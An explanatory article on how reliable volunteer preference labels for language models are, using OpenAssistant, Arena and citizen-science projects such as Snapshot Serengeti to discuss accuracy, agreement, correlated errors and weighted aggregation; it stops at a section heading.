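# How reliable is preference data from large volunteer communities?

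## What are volunteer preference data, and what would make them reliable?

Preference data record which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. Developers use them to train models to give answers that people like, and evaluators use them to rank finished models. Crowd-work marketplaces and specialist vendors pay annotators to do much of the judging, but volunteers do some of it. Thousands of people have joined open projects to write and rate answers in their spare time, and many more mark the better of two replies on a free chatbot website. The reliability of these labels depends partly on what happens to them after volunteers submit them.

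### From a click to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, reads two answers and picks the second. On its own, that click records one person's opinion on one question. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe a route from such choices to a trained model, which they credit to Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI:

1. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them.
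2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.
3. The first model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that its scores rise.

This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the third stage, the reward model replaces the people who did the ranking, and the patterns it learned from their choices shape the chatbot's answers. If the rankers tended to pick the longer reply without checking it, the reward model will score longer replies higher and the chatbot will become wordy.

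The arithmetic that links choices to scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score, and the chance that option A beats option B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A reward model uses a neural network to compute a score for each answer from its text, so it can score answers that nobody has ranked. In a public ranking, each score belongs to a language model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits one score per language model to all the votes and sorts the models by score, so the wine-stain vote becomes one win for whichever model wrote the second answer.

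These two uses place different demands on the labels. Ranking fifty models requires estimating about fifty numbers, and there can be thousands of votes for each. Training a reward model requires learning which features of the text explain people's choices, often from only a few judgements of any given set of answers.

### OpenAssistant and Arena

Most of what researchers know about volunteers in this work comes from two projects. OpenAssistant was an open-source effort to build a chatbot and publish the data behind it. More than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The organisers split the work into single steps. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, another answered it in the role of the assistant, others labelled the messages for spam, rule-breaking and quality, and others ranked competing replies. Kilcher and colleagues chose this design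 because volunteers leave, and someone who did one task and never came back had still contributed usable data.

Volunteers on the project started 66,497 conversations, of which 52,159 never got beyond the opening prompt and 10,968 reached completion. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which ones would go forward. Answering them took more effort, often including outside research, and the project awarded more points for it.

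OpenAssistant gave its volunteers written instructions to read every reply before ranking, prioritize factual accuracy and helpfulness, and disregard length and their own beliefs. They were to rank an admission of ignorance below a correct reply and above a false one. Several people ranked each set of replies independently, and the project merged their rankings into one.

Arena asks for much less. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that do not count towards the ranking, so that brand loyalty does not affect it. Voters get no scoring guide. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that so many strangers would never apply a grading scale in the same way, but that anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

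The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. It moved to its own web address in September 2024 and took the name LMArena. In April 2025 the team announced that it was starting a company and promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". The site took its present name, Arena, in January 2026. By the end of June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to *$100M in eight months*, by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. The title refers to the company's annualised revenue, which reached $100 million within eight months of its first sales of evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

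Chiang and colleagues analysed about 240,000 votes, roughly 0.3% of the present total, so their findings describe an early and much smaller crowd. The site has about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of that gap exists because parts of the site have no voting, but the votes still reflect only the occasions when somebody chose to judge.

An Arena vote can also be used in both of the ways above. It affects the public ranking, and according to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some user feedback with model developers. In 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". An error in the votes can therefore mislead readers of the leaderboard and also affect the next model.

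### Who is doing the judging

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, divide the people around a language model into groups. These include data workers, whose rankings become the "human preferences" that guide training, and end users, who talk to the finished product. Arena's voters belong to both groups because they come to use a chatbot and do an annotator's job along the way.

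Passing voters are quite unlike the people who joined OpenAssistant. A project volunteer has signed up for a cause, has guidelines to read, and may return for weeks. A passing voter has no instructions and no particular commitment, but does have a real question and often knows better than any outsider what a useful answer would look like. A paid annotator usually judges answers to somebody else's question against a client's specification, and the client can test the work and stop paying if it is poor.

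The amount each person contributes also varies widely. Chiang and colleagues compare their Arena data with a well-known set from the AI company Anthropic, in which 143 paid crowd workers account for 338,704 conversations, or nearly 2,400 each. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, though a small number of heavy contributors did a large share of them. Arena's first 90,051 voters averaged 2.7 votes. A developer can find out how good one person's judgements are from 2,400 of them, but this is almost impossible with two or three, so any quality check then has to work on the crowd as a whole.

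### Three senses of "reliable"

A set of labels can be reliable in one sense and useless in another, so it helps to keep the senses apart.

Accuracy is agreement with a known truth. To measure it, organisers include gold items, which are questions they already know the answer to, and count how often contributors get them right. Citizen science, research in which members of the public collect or classify data, has worked this way for two decades, because questions such as which animal is in a photograph have correct answers. Some comparisons of chatbot answers do too. If only one of two replies gets a sum right, a vote for the other is a mistake. But a choice between two competent poems about autumn has no correct answer, so votes on it can't be scored for accuracy.

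Consistency is agreement among judgements, and it needs no truth to compare them with. Between people, the obvious measure is how often two of them choose the same answer. That figure flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

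Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two volunteers judge the same pairs of answers and agree on 72% of them, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick left on 25% of pairs and both pick right on 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

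Kappa depends a good deal on how evenly volunteers use the options. If both volunteers picked left 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 72% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.13. With a "tie" button and all three options used equally, chance agreement would fall to a third and kappa would rise to 0.58. A percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many options there were and how often people used each.

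Low agreement in preference data, such as a kappa of 0.44, may mean that volunteers were careless or that they want different things, and kappa cannot distinguish between these explanations. If every pair had a right answer and two volunteers each chose it about 83% of the time, with independent errors, they would show the observed 72% agreement. Two perfectly careful people with different tastes could produce the same figure.

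Consistency within one person is a cleaner test, because differences between people don't affect it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored, and counted a conflict wherever the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, a widely used collection of preference scores, the median annotator's scores conflicted on more than half of these pairs. In a second collection, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were similar but not identical, but half is still a lot. PRISM's raters were paid, so unstable judgement is not limited to volunteers.

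Validity is the hardest of the three to measure. Labels are valid if they record what the developer wants to know, from the people whose views matter. For example, volunteers can consistently and sincerely choose the medical answer they like better when the developer wanted to know which one was safer to follow.

OpenAssistant had a validity problem that did not come from volunteer error. The project trained its reward models on rankings of human-written replies because it was already collecting those rankings for quality control. OpenAI had used rankings of replies generated by its own model, which are the kind a reward model later has to score. Further training with OpenAssistant's reward models improved results on only some benchmarks, whereas OpenAI had reported uniform gains. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that training the reward models on human-written replies was part of the reason,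 but they had not tested this.

Validity also depends on whose preferences the labels contain. In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so the survey leans towards the most active members. The skew is harder to dismiss because those members also supplied a large share of the data. In Arena's early data, 77% of conversations were in English.

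### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

People train and rank models using many votes, so the quality of the combined result matters more than the quality of a single vote. How much combining votes improves quality depends on the kind of error they contain.

Random errors, such as misreadings, slips of the mouse and moments of inattention, differ from person to person, so they tend to cancel out. Suppose each volunteer has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, independently of the others. A majority vote among three volunteers will be right 78% of the time, and among eleven, 92% of the time. Volunteers who are mediocre judges individually can therefore be good judges as a group, which is the main reason to hope that they might replace specialists.

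Systematic error is error that contributors share, and more labels do not remove it. Suppose a confident, well-formatted, false answer misleads most readers, so that each volunteer has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. A majority vote among three volunteers is then right 35% of the time, and among eleven, 25%. Adding volunteers makes the result less accurate and would also make them look more united.

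The same thing happens in a ranking, though it is harder to see. When Chiang and colleagues wrote, Arena had about 8,000 votes per model on average. If those votes were independent, an average model's win rate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, compared with ten points for 100 votes. That margin covers only random error. If voters' shared liking for long answers adds three points to a wordy model's win rate, it will still add three points at 8 million votes, when the margin of error is only a few hundredths of a point.

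## How accurate are volunteers when a question has a right answer?

The question of which animal is in a photograph has a right answer, so wildlife researchers can measure how often volunteers are wrong and how much combining their answers helps. In Snapshot Serengeti, one of the best-documented cases, researchers placed 225 motion-triggered cameras in Serengeti National Park, Tanzania, and posted the pictures on a public website, where more than 28,000 volunteers identified the animals in 1.51 million images. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) compared the volunteers' answers with experts' answers in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*.

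### Snapshot Serengeti

The volunteers' only training was a short tutorial on how the site worked, and nobody tested them before they began. Each volunteer looked at a burst of one to three photographs and chose from 48 species or groups of species. Beginners could narrow the list by features such as horn shape or coat pattern. The site had a "nothing here" button but no "don't know" button, because student volunteers had overused "don't know" in an earlier trial.

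The site showed each image to several people and normally retired it once ten of them had named the same species or the first five had all clicked "nothing here". Disputed images stayed up until they had 25 species identifications. Volunteers classified images faster than the cameras produced them, so the site showed many of them again, and each image ended up with about 27 answers on average.

The researchers combined these answers by plurality vote, one of the simplest aggregation methods. The species with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. One photograph of a spotted hyena, for instance, received ten votes for hyena, two for warthog, one for jackal and one for wildcat.

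Experts then examined a random sample of 3,829 images, and the crowd's answer matched theirs on 3,750, or 97.9%. In 29 of the 79 mismatches, the experts could not identify the animal either. Without those 29 images, agreement was nearly 99%. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time.

The crowd did slightly better than individual experts, who matched the final expert verdict on 96.6% of images. Experts also get tired and click on the wrong animal. But the way the researchers reached the final verdict may slightly favour the crowd. Two of them made the decision whenever an expert disagreed with the crowd or marked an image as difficult. They had less reason to recheck an image when the expert and the crowd agreed, so mistakes they shared could have stayed in the reference answers.

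The sample also left out images in which volunteers typically reported more than one species, about 6% of the total. An earlier check of 4,149 image sets included such images, and the crowd was right about 97% of the time (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015, *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*). In 42 of those sets, the crowd named only one of the two species present.

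Most projects could not collect 27 answers per image. To find out how many are enough, the researchers repeatedly drew smaller random samples from the answers for each image. Five answers gave about 90% accuracy and ten gave 95%. After 20, accuracy levelled off at around 98%.

Disagreement among the volunteers was a good guide to which answers to doubt. The researchers measured it with an evenness score, which is 0 when everyone names the same species and 1 when the votes are spread equally over all the species named. The hyena photograph scores about 0.65. The crowd was right on 99.8% of the images that scored below 0.5, but on only 71% of those that scored above 0.75. A project can therefore accept most answers and send the disputed ones to an expert.

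### Rare animals

The crowd correctly identified every giraffe and hippopotamus that the experts checked, but only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves, which are small, insect-eating relatives of hyenas. These errors barely affect the overall accuracy because wildebeest and zebra make up about half of the identifications in the project's published data.

In the random sample of 4,149 image sets, 1,740 contained wildebeest, and the crowd got 1,727 of those right. Three contained jackals and two contained aardwolves, and the crowd got one of each right. A volunteer who never reported an aardwolf would have been right about whether one was present in 99.95% of the sample.

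Two animals are too few to estimate an error rate. For the 2016 analysis, the researchers enlarged the sample to 5,558 images by adding more that the crowd had labelled as rare species. With these images they could measure how often the crowd is wrong when it reports an aardwolf, but not how many aardwolves it has labelled as something else. Those mislabelled images are scattered among hundreds of thousands of others, and finding them takes a random sample, which contains hardly any aardwolves.

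Extra votes also helped less with rare animals. Volunteers tended to overlook jackals and aardwolves, and accuracy on them improved little after about ten votes. They reported civets, genets and striped hyenas too often, and accuracy on those stayed low even with 30 votes. Swanson and colleagues suggest that people get little practice with rare species and are especially keen to find one. Many volunteers share both tendencies, so the resulting errors are systematic. The researchers propose that an expert review every disputed image that the crowd has labelled as the rare species or a lookalike.

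### Counting animals

Volunteers also counted the animals in each image, choosing an exact number up to ten, "11–50" or "51+". Even experts agreed with each other only 74% of the time on the 135 images that more than one of them had counted. The crowd's median count matched the expert count about as often, on 75% of images.

Given the experts' own results, 75% is about as high as anyone could expect, even though it is well below the 97.9% for species. In the earlier sample, the crowd's count was exactly right for 97.5% of images with one animal but only 18.5% of those with ten.

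Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. When there were animals in both the foreground and the background, the counts tended to form two clusters, presumably because some volunteers counted the whole herd and others only the animals nearby. A median can't determine which count the researchers wanted, but they could have made that clear in the instructions.

### How typical is Serengeti?

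The same voting rule has been less accurate elsewhere. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* (Egna, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) compared Serengeti with two other camera projects. The crowd was 93.5% accurate in the Peruvian rainforest and 83.4% accurate in northern Kenya.

In nearly 90% of the Kenyan errors, the crowd called an image empty when it contained an animal. A giraffe far in the background might get one vote, against nine for "empty". Most of the Serengeti cameras took three photographs each time, so volunteers could notice an animal by its movement, but the Kenyan cameras took only one. The experts who checked the Kenyan images saw them in order and could spot changes between them, while the volunteers saw them in random order. Asking more volunteers would not have helped much, because nearly all of them were missing the same clue.

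The gap between the projects is probably smaller than it looks. Swanson and colleagues list the errors for their 4,149 image sets, and none is an animal in an image that the crowd had called empty. Their sample seems to have contained only images in which volunteers had already found something. If we also leave missed animals out of the Kenyan results, the crowd there named the right species 98% of the time. Serengeti's 97.9% is therefore good evidence that volunteers can name an animal they have seen, but little evidence of how often they fail to see one.

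Volunteers marking birds in aerial photographs had the same difficulty, according to *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery* (2025). Their marks coincided with the experts' for 81% of birds, and for those birds the two groups agreed on the type 99.4% of the time. The volunteers' total count was 91% of the experts'. *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images* (2025) reports similar accuracy for iguanas.

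Two reviews cover many more projects and give rather different impressions. In *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) argue that volunteers can match professionals if a project is well designed. They put volunteers' typical accuracy in identifying species at 70–95%, depending heavily on the task. In one study, volunteers correctly identified 82% of "easy" plants and 65% of "hard" ones. In another, they correctly identified a street tree's genus 94% of the time but its species only 79%. Professionals make mistakes too. Even in ideal conditions, experienced observers counting moose from the air in Alaska recorded only 68% of the animals known to be there.

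Kosmala and colleagues found that successful projects usually combine several safeguards. Many revise the task after seeing where people go wrong. For example, a stream-monitoring programme in Virginia first had volunteers record which creatures were present. This consistently made streams look healthier than they were, so the programme had volunteers count the creatures instead. Other projects train volunteers, collect several answers per item or give more weight to skilled contributors. Project FeederWatch, which records birds at garden feeders, uses software to flag unlikely sightings for experts to check. Over three years, it flagged only 1.3% of all sightings.

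Some of the clearest evidence supports training volunteers. *Practice makes the expert* (2023) found that trained volunteers agreed with one another as often as experts did on most stages of plant growth in photographs, while untrained volunteers agreed less often on flowering and fruiting. In *Marine Citizen Science and the Conservation of Mediterranean Corals* (2023), divers with two days of training gave more consistent estimates of coral damage than divers with one day.

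Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, counted results instead of looking for good practice. They collected 63 ecological and environmental studies published before 2014 that had compared volunteers' data with reference data, usually from professionals. These contained 1,363 separate comparisons. The reviewers set a minimum standard for each of the main statistical methods and admitted that the standards were fairly low:

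| How the study compared the data | Minimum standard | Comparisons | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | at least 80% | 525 | 55% |
| Test for a difference | no significant difference | 528 | 62% |
| Correlation | at least 0.5 | 81 | 51% |

These shares may overstate volunteers' accuracy, because percentage agreement includes agreement by chance and a small study can easily miss a real difference. When the reviewers pooled the tests for a difference, they found that volunteers' and professionals' data differed significantly overall. Yet 73% of the studies' abstracts described the volunteers' data favourably and 13% unfavourably. A study with twenty comparisons can report only the few tasks that volunteers did well, and researchers have no agreed definition of "reliable".

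The two reviews don't really conflict. Kosmala and colleagues show what volunteers can achieve in projects with good safeguards. Two of the four reviewers had worked on Snapshot Serengeti. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues show how often volunteers' data passed a modest test across the literature. Their review is the better guide to how a new project will turn out if it is designed without much care.

Both draw on published work, which probably makes volunteers look more accurate than they are, because projects with very poor data are unlikely to produce a paper. The studies that Aceves-Bueno and colleagues found were mostly designed to test data quality, so their organisers had thought about it, and three-quarters of them trained their volunteers. Training was associated with about 22 percentage points more agreement, although the statistical model behind that estimate explained only a fifth of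 the variation. The selection of studies may also understate accuracy in some ways, because most were short and only two had more than 1,000 participants, and large, long-running projects may do better.

It is often hard to find out how a project checks its data. Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, looked at 259 schemes that had contributed to published research and found no information on checking for 117 of them. Experts checked the data in 118 of the other 142 schemes, and only 24 relied on agreement among participants. Much of the good reputation of volunteers' data therefore depends on experts correcting it afterwards.

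### Why combining answers works

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Each voter must be more likely than not to choose correctly, and one voter's mistakes must not make another's more likely.

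If five voters are each independently right 70% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is 84%. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (31%), that exactly four are right (36%), and that all five are right (17%).

The gain from majority voting depends on how accurate the voters are. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 58% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time in a group of five and only about 2% of the time in a group of 101.

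If volunteers are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of five should be right 97% of the time, but five Serengeti volunteers were right only about 90% of the time. If anything, they should have beaten the theorem's figure, because they had 48 species to choose from. Wrong guesses can scatter over many species, as they did for the hyena, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that some images, such as a blurred animal at dusk, are hard for almost everybody, so many volunteers get them wrong at once.

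Statisticians describe this overlap as a correlation between voters' errors, usually written ρ (rho). It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes the same ones. Suppose that n votes all have the same variance, σ², and that every pair of them has the same correlation. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent votes has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

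m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 25 votes are worth about 7 independent votes (25 / 3.4). *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

| Votes collected | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
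| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 between voters' errors would be hard to notice. Two voters who are each right 70% of the time will both be right on 49% of items if their errors are independent, and on 51% if the correlation is 0.1. Yet with that correlation, a million votes on an item give no more information than ten independent ones. Once a project has ten or twenty answers per item, it will usually gain more by finding people who make different mistakes, or by giving everyone better information, than by collecting more votes of the same kind.

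### How preference comparisons differ

Volunteers did well in Snapshot Serengeti because each image had a right answer, most people could find it, and their mistakes varied enough to be outvoted. The project also collected many answers per image and had experts check a sample. Preference data usually lack at least two of these advantages.

Often there is no right answer, as with the two poems about autumn. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, connect such theorems with the view that voting should "track the truth" rather than represent people's preferences fairly. When there is no right answer, extra votes only give a more precise estimate of what these volunteers like.

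Most comparisons on Arena also get only one vote, from the visitor who asked the question. This matters less for a public ranking, which pools the votes, than for a reward model, which is trained on the individual pairs. In Serengeti, using one volunteer per image would have left errors in about 15% of the images, with no disagreement between volunteers to show which ones. OpenAssistant was closer to Serengeti, since several volunteers ranked each set of replies.

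Even when a comparison has a right answer and several people judge it, they choose between only two replies, so the wrong votes all go to the same reply instead of scattering as they did for the hyena. Whether volunteers choose better than chance also depends on the question. They may be good at spotting a reply that ignores the request but bad at spotting a false claim in a confidently worded one, much as the Kenyan volunteers could name a giraffe but often failed to see it.

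Accuracy is also hard to measure when faults are rare. If one reply in a thousand contains a dangerous mistake, volunteers who miss every one can still be right about the safety of 99.9% of replies. A random check of a few hundred replies would probably include none of these mistakes. Planet Hunters, in which volunteers search telescope data for signs of planets, mixes artificial signals with the real data and records how many the volunteers find. Organisers of a preference project could similarly plant replies with known faults among the ordinary ones.

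## How much do volunteers differ in skill, and how should their labels be weighted?

Organisers can use gold items to measure how much volunteers differ in accuracy, as well as their average accuracy. Brenskelle, Guralnick and colleagues (2020) measured both in *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images*, using about 6,000 digitised herbarium sheets (pressed plants mounted on paper). They recorded whether each sheet showed flowers, fruits and unfolded leaves, then gave the same task to two groups. The first was 18 students, staff and associates of the Florida Museum of Natural History, who had a short training session and a printed handbook and all scored the same number of images. The second was 392 volunteers on the website Notes from Nature, who had the handbook on screen and could stop whenever they liked.

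Both groups were right more than 90% of the time on average, and the museum group was 2.8 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy varied much more among the online volunteers. A statistical model that included who gave each answer explained 27.4% of the variation in accuracy online and 6.2% in person (conditional R²). Other factors, such as the type of plant, explained 7.9% and 1.6% on their own, so the individual volunteer added about 20 percentage points online and 5 in person. The online model covers only the 50 people who scored at least 30 images, which leaves out most of the casual visitors.

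### Who turns out to be good?

Neither botanical experience nor career level, which a registration form could record, significantly predicted accuracy in the museum group. That group had only 18 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and experience came close to significance (p = 0.063, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The researchers did not test either factor in the online group. Time taken had no detectable effect on accuracy in either group, although one person at the museum scored 600 images in 25 minutes and another took more than 160 minutes.

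The number of images a volunteer had scored online was more informative:

| Images scored | Accuracy | Number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 82% | 70 |
| 2 to 5 | 82% | 144 |
| 6 to 29 | 86% | 128 |
| 30 to 100 | 88% | 27 |
| More than 100 | 96% | 23 |

People may improve with practice, or those who are good at the task may be more likely to stay. Comparing different people can't distinguish between these explanations.

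The same pattern appears in Space Warps, a project in which volunteers search telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or multiple images. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) found in *Space Warps* that volunteers who classified more images had higher measured skill, and that almost no one who classified a very large number did so badly. But Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* that part of this rise comes from how skill is measured. The software initially treats every volunteer as a guesser and raises its estimate of their skill as evidence comes in, so even someone who never improved would appear to be improving.

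De Lellis, Nakayama and Porfiri (2019), in *Using demographics toward efficient data classification in citizen science*, tried to avoid testing each volunteer by grouping them by education or by stated interest in the environment. They used answers from 88 people who viewed 31 photographs of the Gowanus Canal, a polluted waterway in Brooklyn, and had five seconds to say whether the object in each one threatened the environment. The researchers estimated each group's pattern of errors from about half of the volunteers and used it to interpret the answers of the rest. This beat a majority vote of the same people in more than 72.7% of simulated trials, and in up to 92.6% when the groups were based on interest.

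This result is weaker support for using demographics than it seems, because neither education nor interest was correlated with accuracy, and the majority vote was an unusually weak baseline. By the study's counts, only 928 of 2,306 definite answers (40%) were right. Volunteers clicked "threat" on 35% of the photographs that showed a threat and 55% of those that did not. A majority vote counts these clicks as evidence of a threat, whereas a model fitted to this pattern can treat them as weak evidence of no threat. The researchers didn't test a version that put all the volunteers in one group, so the grouping may have added little. They also estimated the error patterns from the same 31 photographs that they used for the test, so the patterns might not hold for new ones.

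### Counting every vote equally

Plurality voting counts every vote equally, regardless of the volunteer's skill. It needs no gold items and no record of who voted, so it works even with anonymous visitors who answer one question and leave. But it assumes that the right answer usually gets the most votes.

In the herbarium study, a single online volunteer was right 93.5% of the time, and the majority answer of three volunteers was right 96.5% of the time. The majority would have been right 98.8% of the time if the volunteers' errors had been independent, but some sheets were presumably hard for everyone, as some of the Serengeti photographs were. Brenskelle and colleagues suggest collecting two answers per image and asking a third person only if they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three with less work.

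A majority can also be the wrong amount of agreement to ask for. In *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images*, 20 or 30 volunteers said whether each image contained an iguana, and the researchers tested different rules on 4,345 images that experts had checked. The best rule was to report an iguana if at least five volunteers had seen one:

| Phase of the project | Agreement with experts, majority | Agreement with experts, five votes | Images with iguanas that the five-vote rule found |
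|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% | 68% |
| 2 | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 70% |

The lower threshold worked better because volunteers missed iguanas far more often than they reported ones that weren't there. Marine iguanas are hard to see because they are dark and sit on dark rocks. Even with only five votes needed, the crowd reported an iguana in 0.4% of the empty images. The researchers suspect that only a few skilled volunteers could spot the iguanas in the hardest images, and that under a majority rule the other volunteers would outvote them.

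Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 20 volunteers has a 40% chance of noticing a well-hidden iguana and a 5% chance of reporting one in an empty image, independently of the others. A majority rule, which needs 11 votes, would find 13% of the iguanas. A rule that needs only five votes would find 95% of them and raise a false alarm on about 0.3% of empty images.

The right threshold depends on the task. In a project that counted animals on Año Nuevo Island in California, volunteers were more likely to report animals that weren't there than to miss real ones, so a low threshold would have made the counts worse. Organisers need a set of gold items to find out which error is more common. The iguana researchers chose a threshold of five votes because it did best on their gold images, then reported its accuracy on those same images, so its advantage may be slightly smaller on new ones.

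They also tried leaving out volunteers who had not logged in, who supplied 16% of the answers. Accuracy on images with iguanas fell by 9% in the first phase and 2% in the second, and did not change in the third. Some of the fall may be because five votes are harder to reach with fewer voters. Still, there was no sign that anonymous volunteers were worse, and one of them had classified more than 11,000 images.

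### Giving accurate volunteers more weight

If organisers know how accurate each volunteer is, they can count some votes for more than others. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, volunteers make their errors independently, and a particular volunteer is right with probability p whichever answer is true. The best weight for that person's vote is the natural logarithm of the odds that they are right:

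weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A volunteer who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because their vote carries no information. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. Someone who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts for the opposite answer.

Suppose the volunteer who is right 90% of the time says yes and five who are each right 60% of the time say no. The five have a combined weight of 2.03, less than the first volunteer's 2.20, so the weighted result is yes, although a simple majority vote would be no by five to one. The odds in favour of yes are 9 to 1 from the first volunteer and about 1 to 7.6 from the other five, which leaves a 54% chance that yes is right. If a sixth volunteer with 60% accuracy also said no, the weighted result would change to no.

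Nobody knows p, and a short test gives a poor estimate of it. A volunteer who gets nine gold items out of ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to more than 99%, which corresponds to weights from about 0.2 to about 6. A perfect score produces an infinite weight, so that volunteer could overrule any number of others. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everybody's record. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, which gives a weight of 1.79.

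Gold items also take up time that volunteers could have spent on new items. They have to resemble the real task, because if they are too easy, everyone looks skilled and the weights come out too high.

### Estimating skill without gold items

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating volunteers' skill and the right answers together. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) describes it as a model for combining doctors' diagnoses, and many later methods extend it.

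The Dawid–Skene model describes each person with a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often they give each answer when each answer is true. This captures more than a single accuracy figure, because people can lean towards one kind of mistake. Here are two imaginary volunteers who are looking for some object in photographs:

| Volunteer | Says yes when the object is there | Says yes when it is not | Effect of a yes on the odds | Effect of a no on the odds |
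|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 1% | × 60 | × 0.40 |
| Eager | 90% | 30% | × 3 | × 0.14 |

The cautious volunteer's "yes" is strong evidence that the object is there, but their "no" is weaker evidence than the eager volunteer's because the cautious volunteer misses many objects.

With gold items, organisers could fill in these tables by counting. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the volunteers' answers alone and alternates between two calculations, which *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out for yes-or-no questions:

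1. Start with a rough guess at each person's confusion matrix, for example by comparing their answers with the majority's.
2. Treat the matrices as correct, and calculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.
3. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate everyone's matrix.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers hardly change, then choose the more probable answer for each item.

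Suppose five volunteers label the same items. Ana and Ben each agree with the majority 90% of the time, and the other three each agree 65% of the time. Each person gets one weight instead of a full matrix, to keep the arithmetic simple. Ana and Ben then have a combined weight of 4.39, and the other three have 1.86. The answer now changes to Ana and Ben's wherever the other three had outvoted them. In the next round, Ana and Ben look even more accurate and the other three less so.

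Weighting people by their estimated skill is useful when a few experts work among many careless people, since the experts tend to agree with one another and the careless people don't. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which this method identifies the experts, while a majority vote lets the careless people outvote them. In a second example, each expert knows only one type of item. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a person is equally skilled on all items with the same true answer, so it gives these specialists a lot of weight on items they know nothing about. A majority vote does better there because it relies less on assumptions about how people behave.

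The model also assumes that, for a given true answer, people make mistakes independently of one another. When many people are misled in the same way, the model counts their agreement as evidence of skill and lowers the weight of anyone who was not misled.

Finally, the model needs many answers from each person. A confusion matrix for yes-or-no questions has only two numbers to estimate, but one for Snapshot Serengeti's 48 options would have 2,256, and few volunteers will identify that many animals.

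### Updating the odds after each vote

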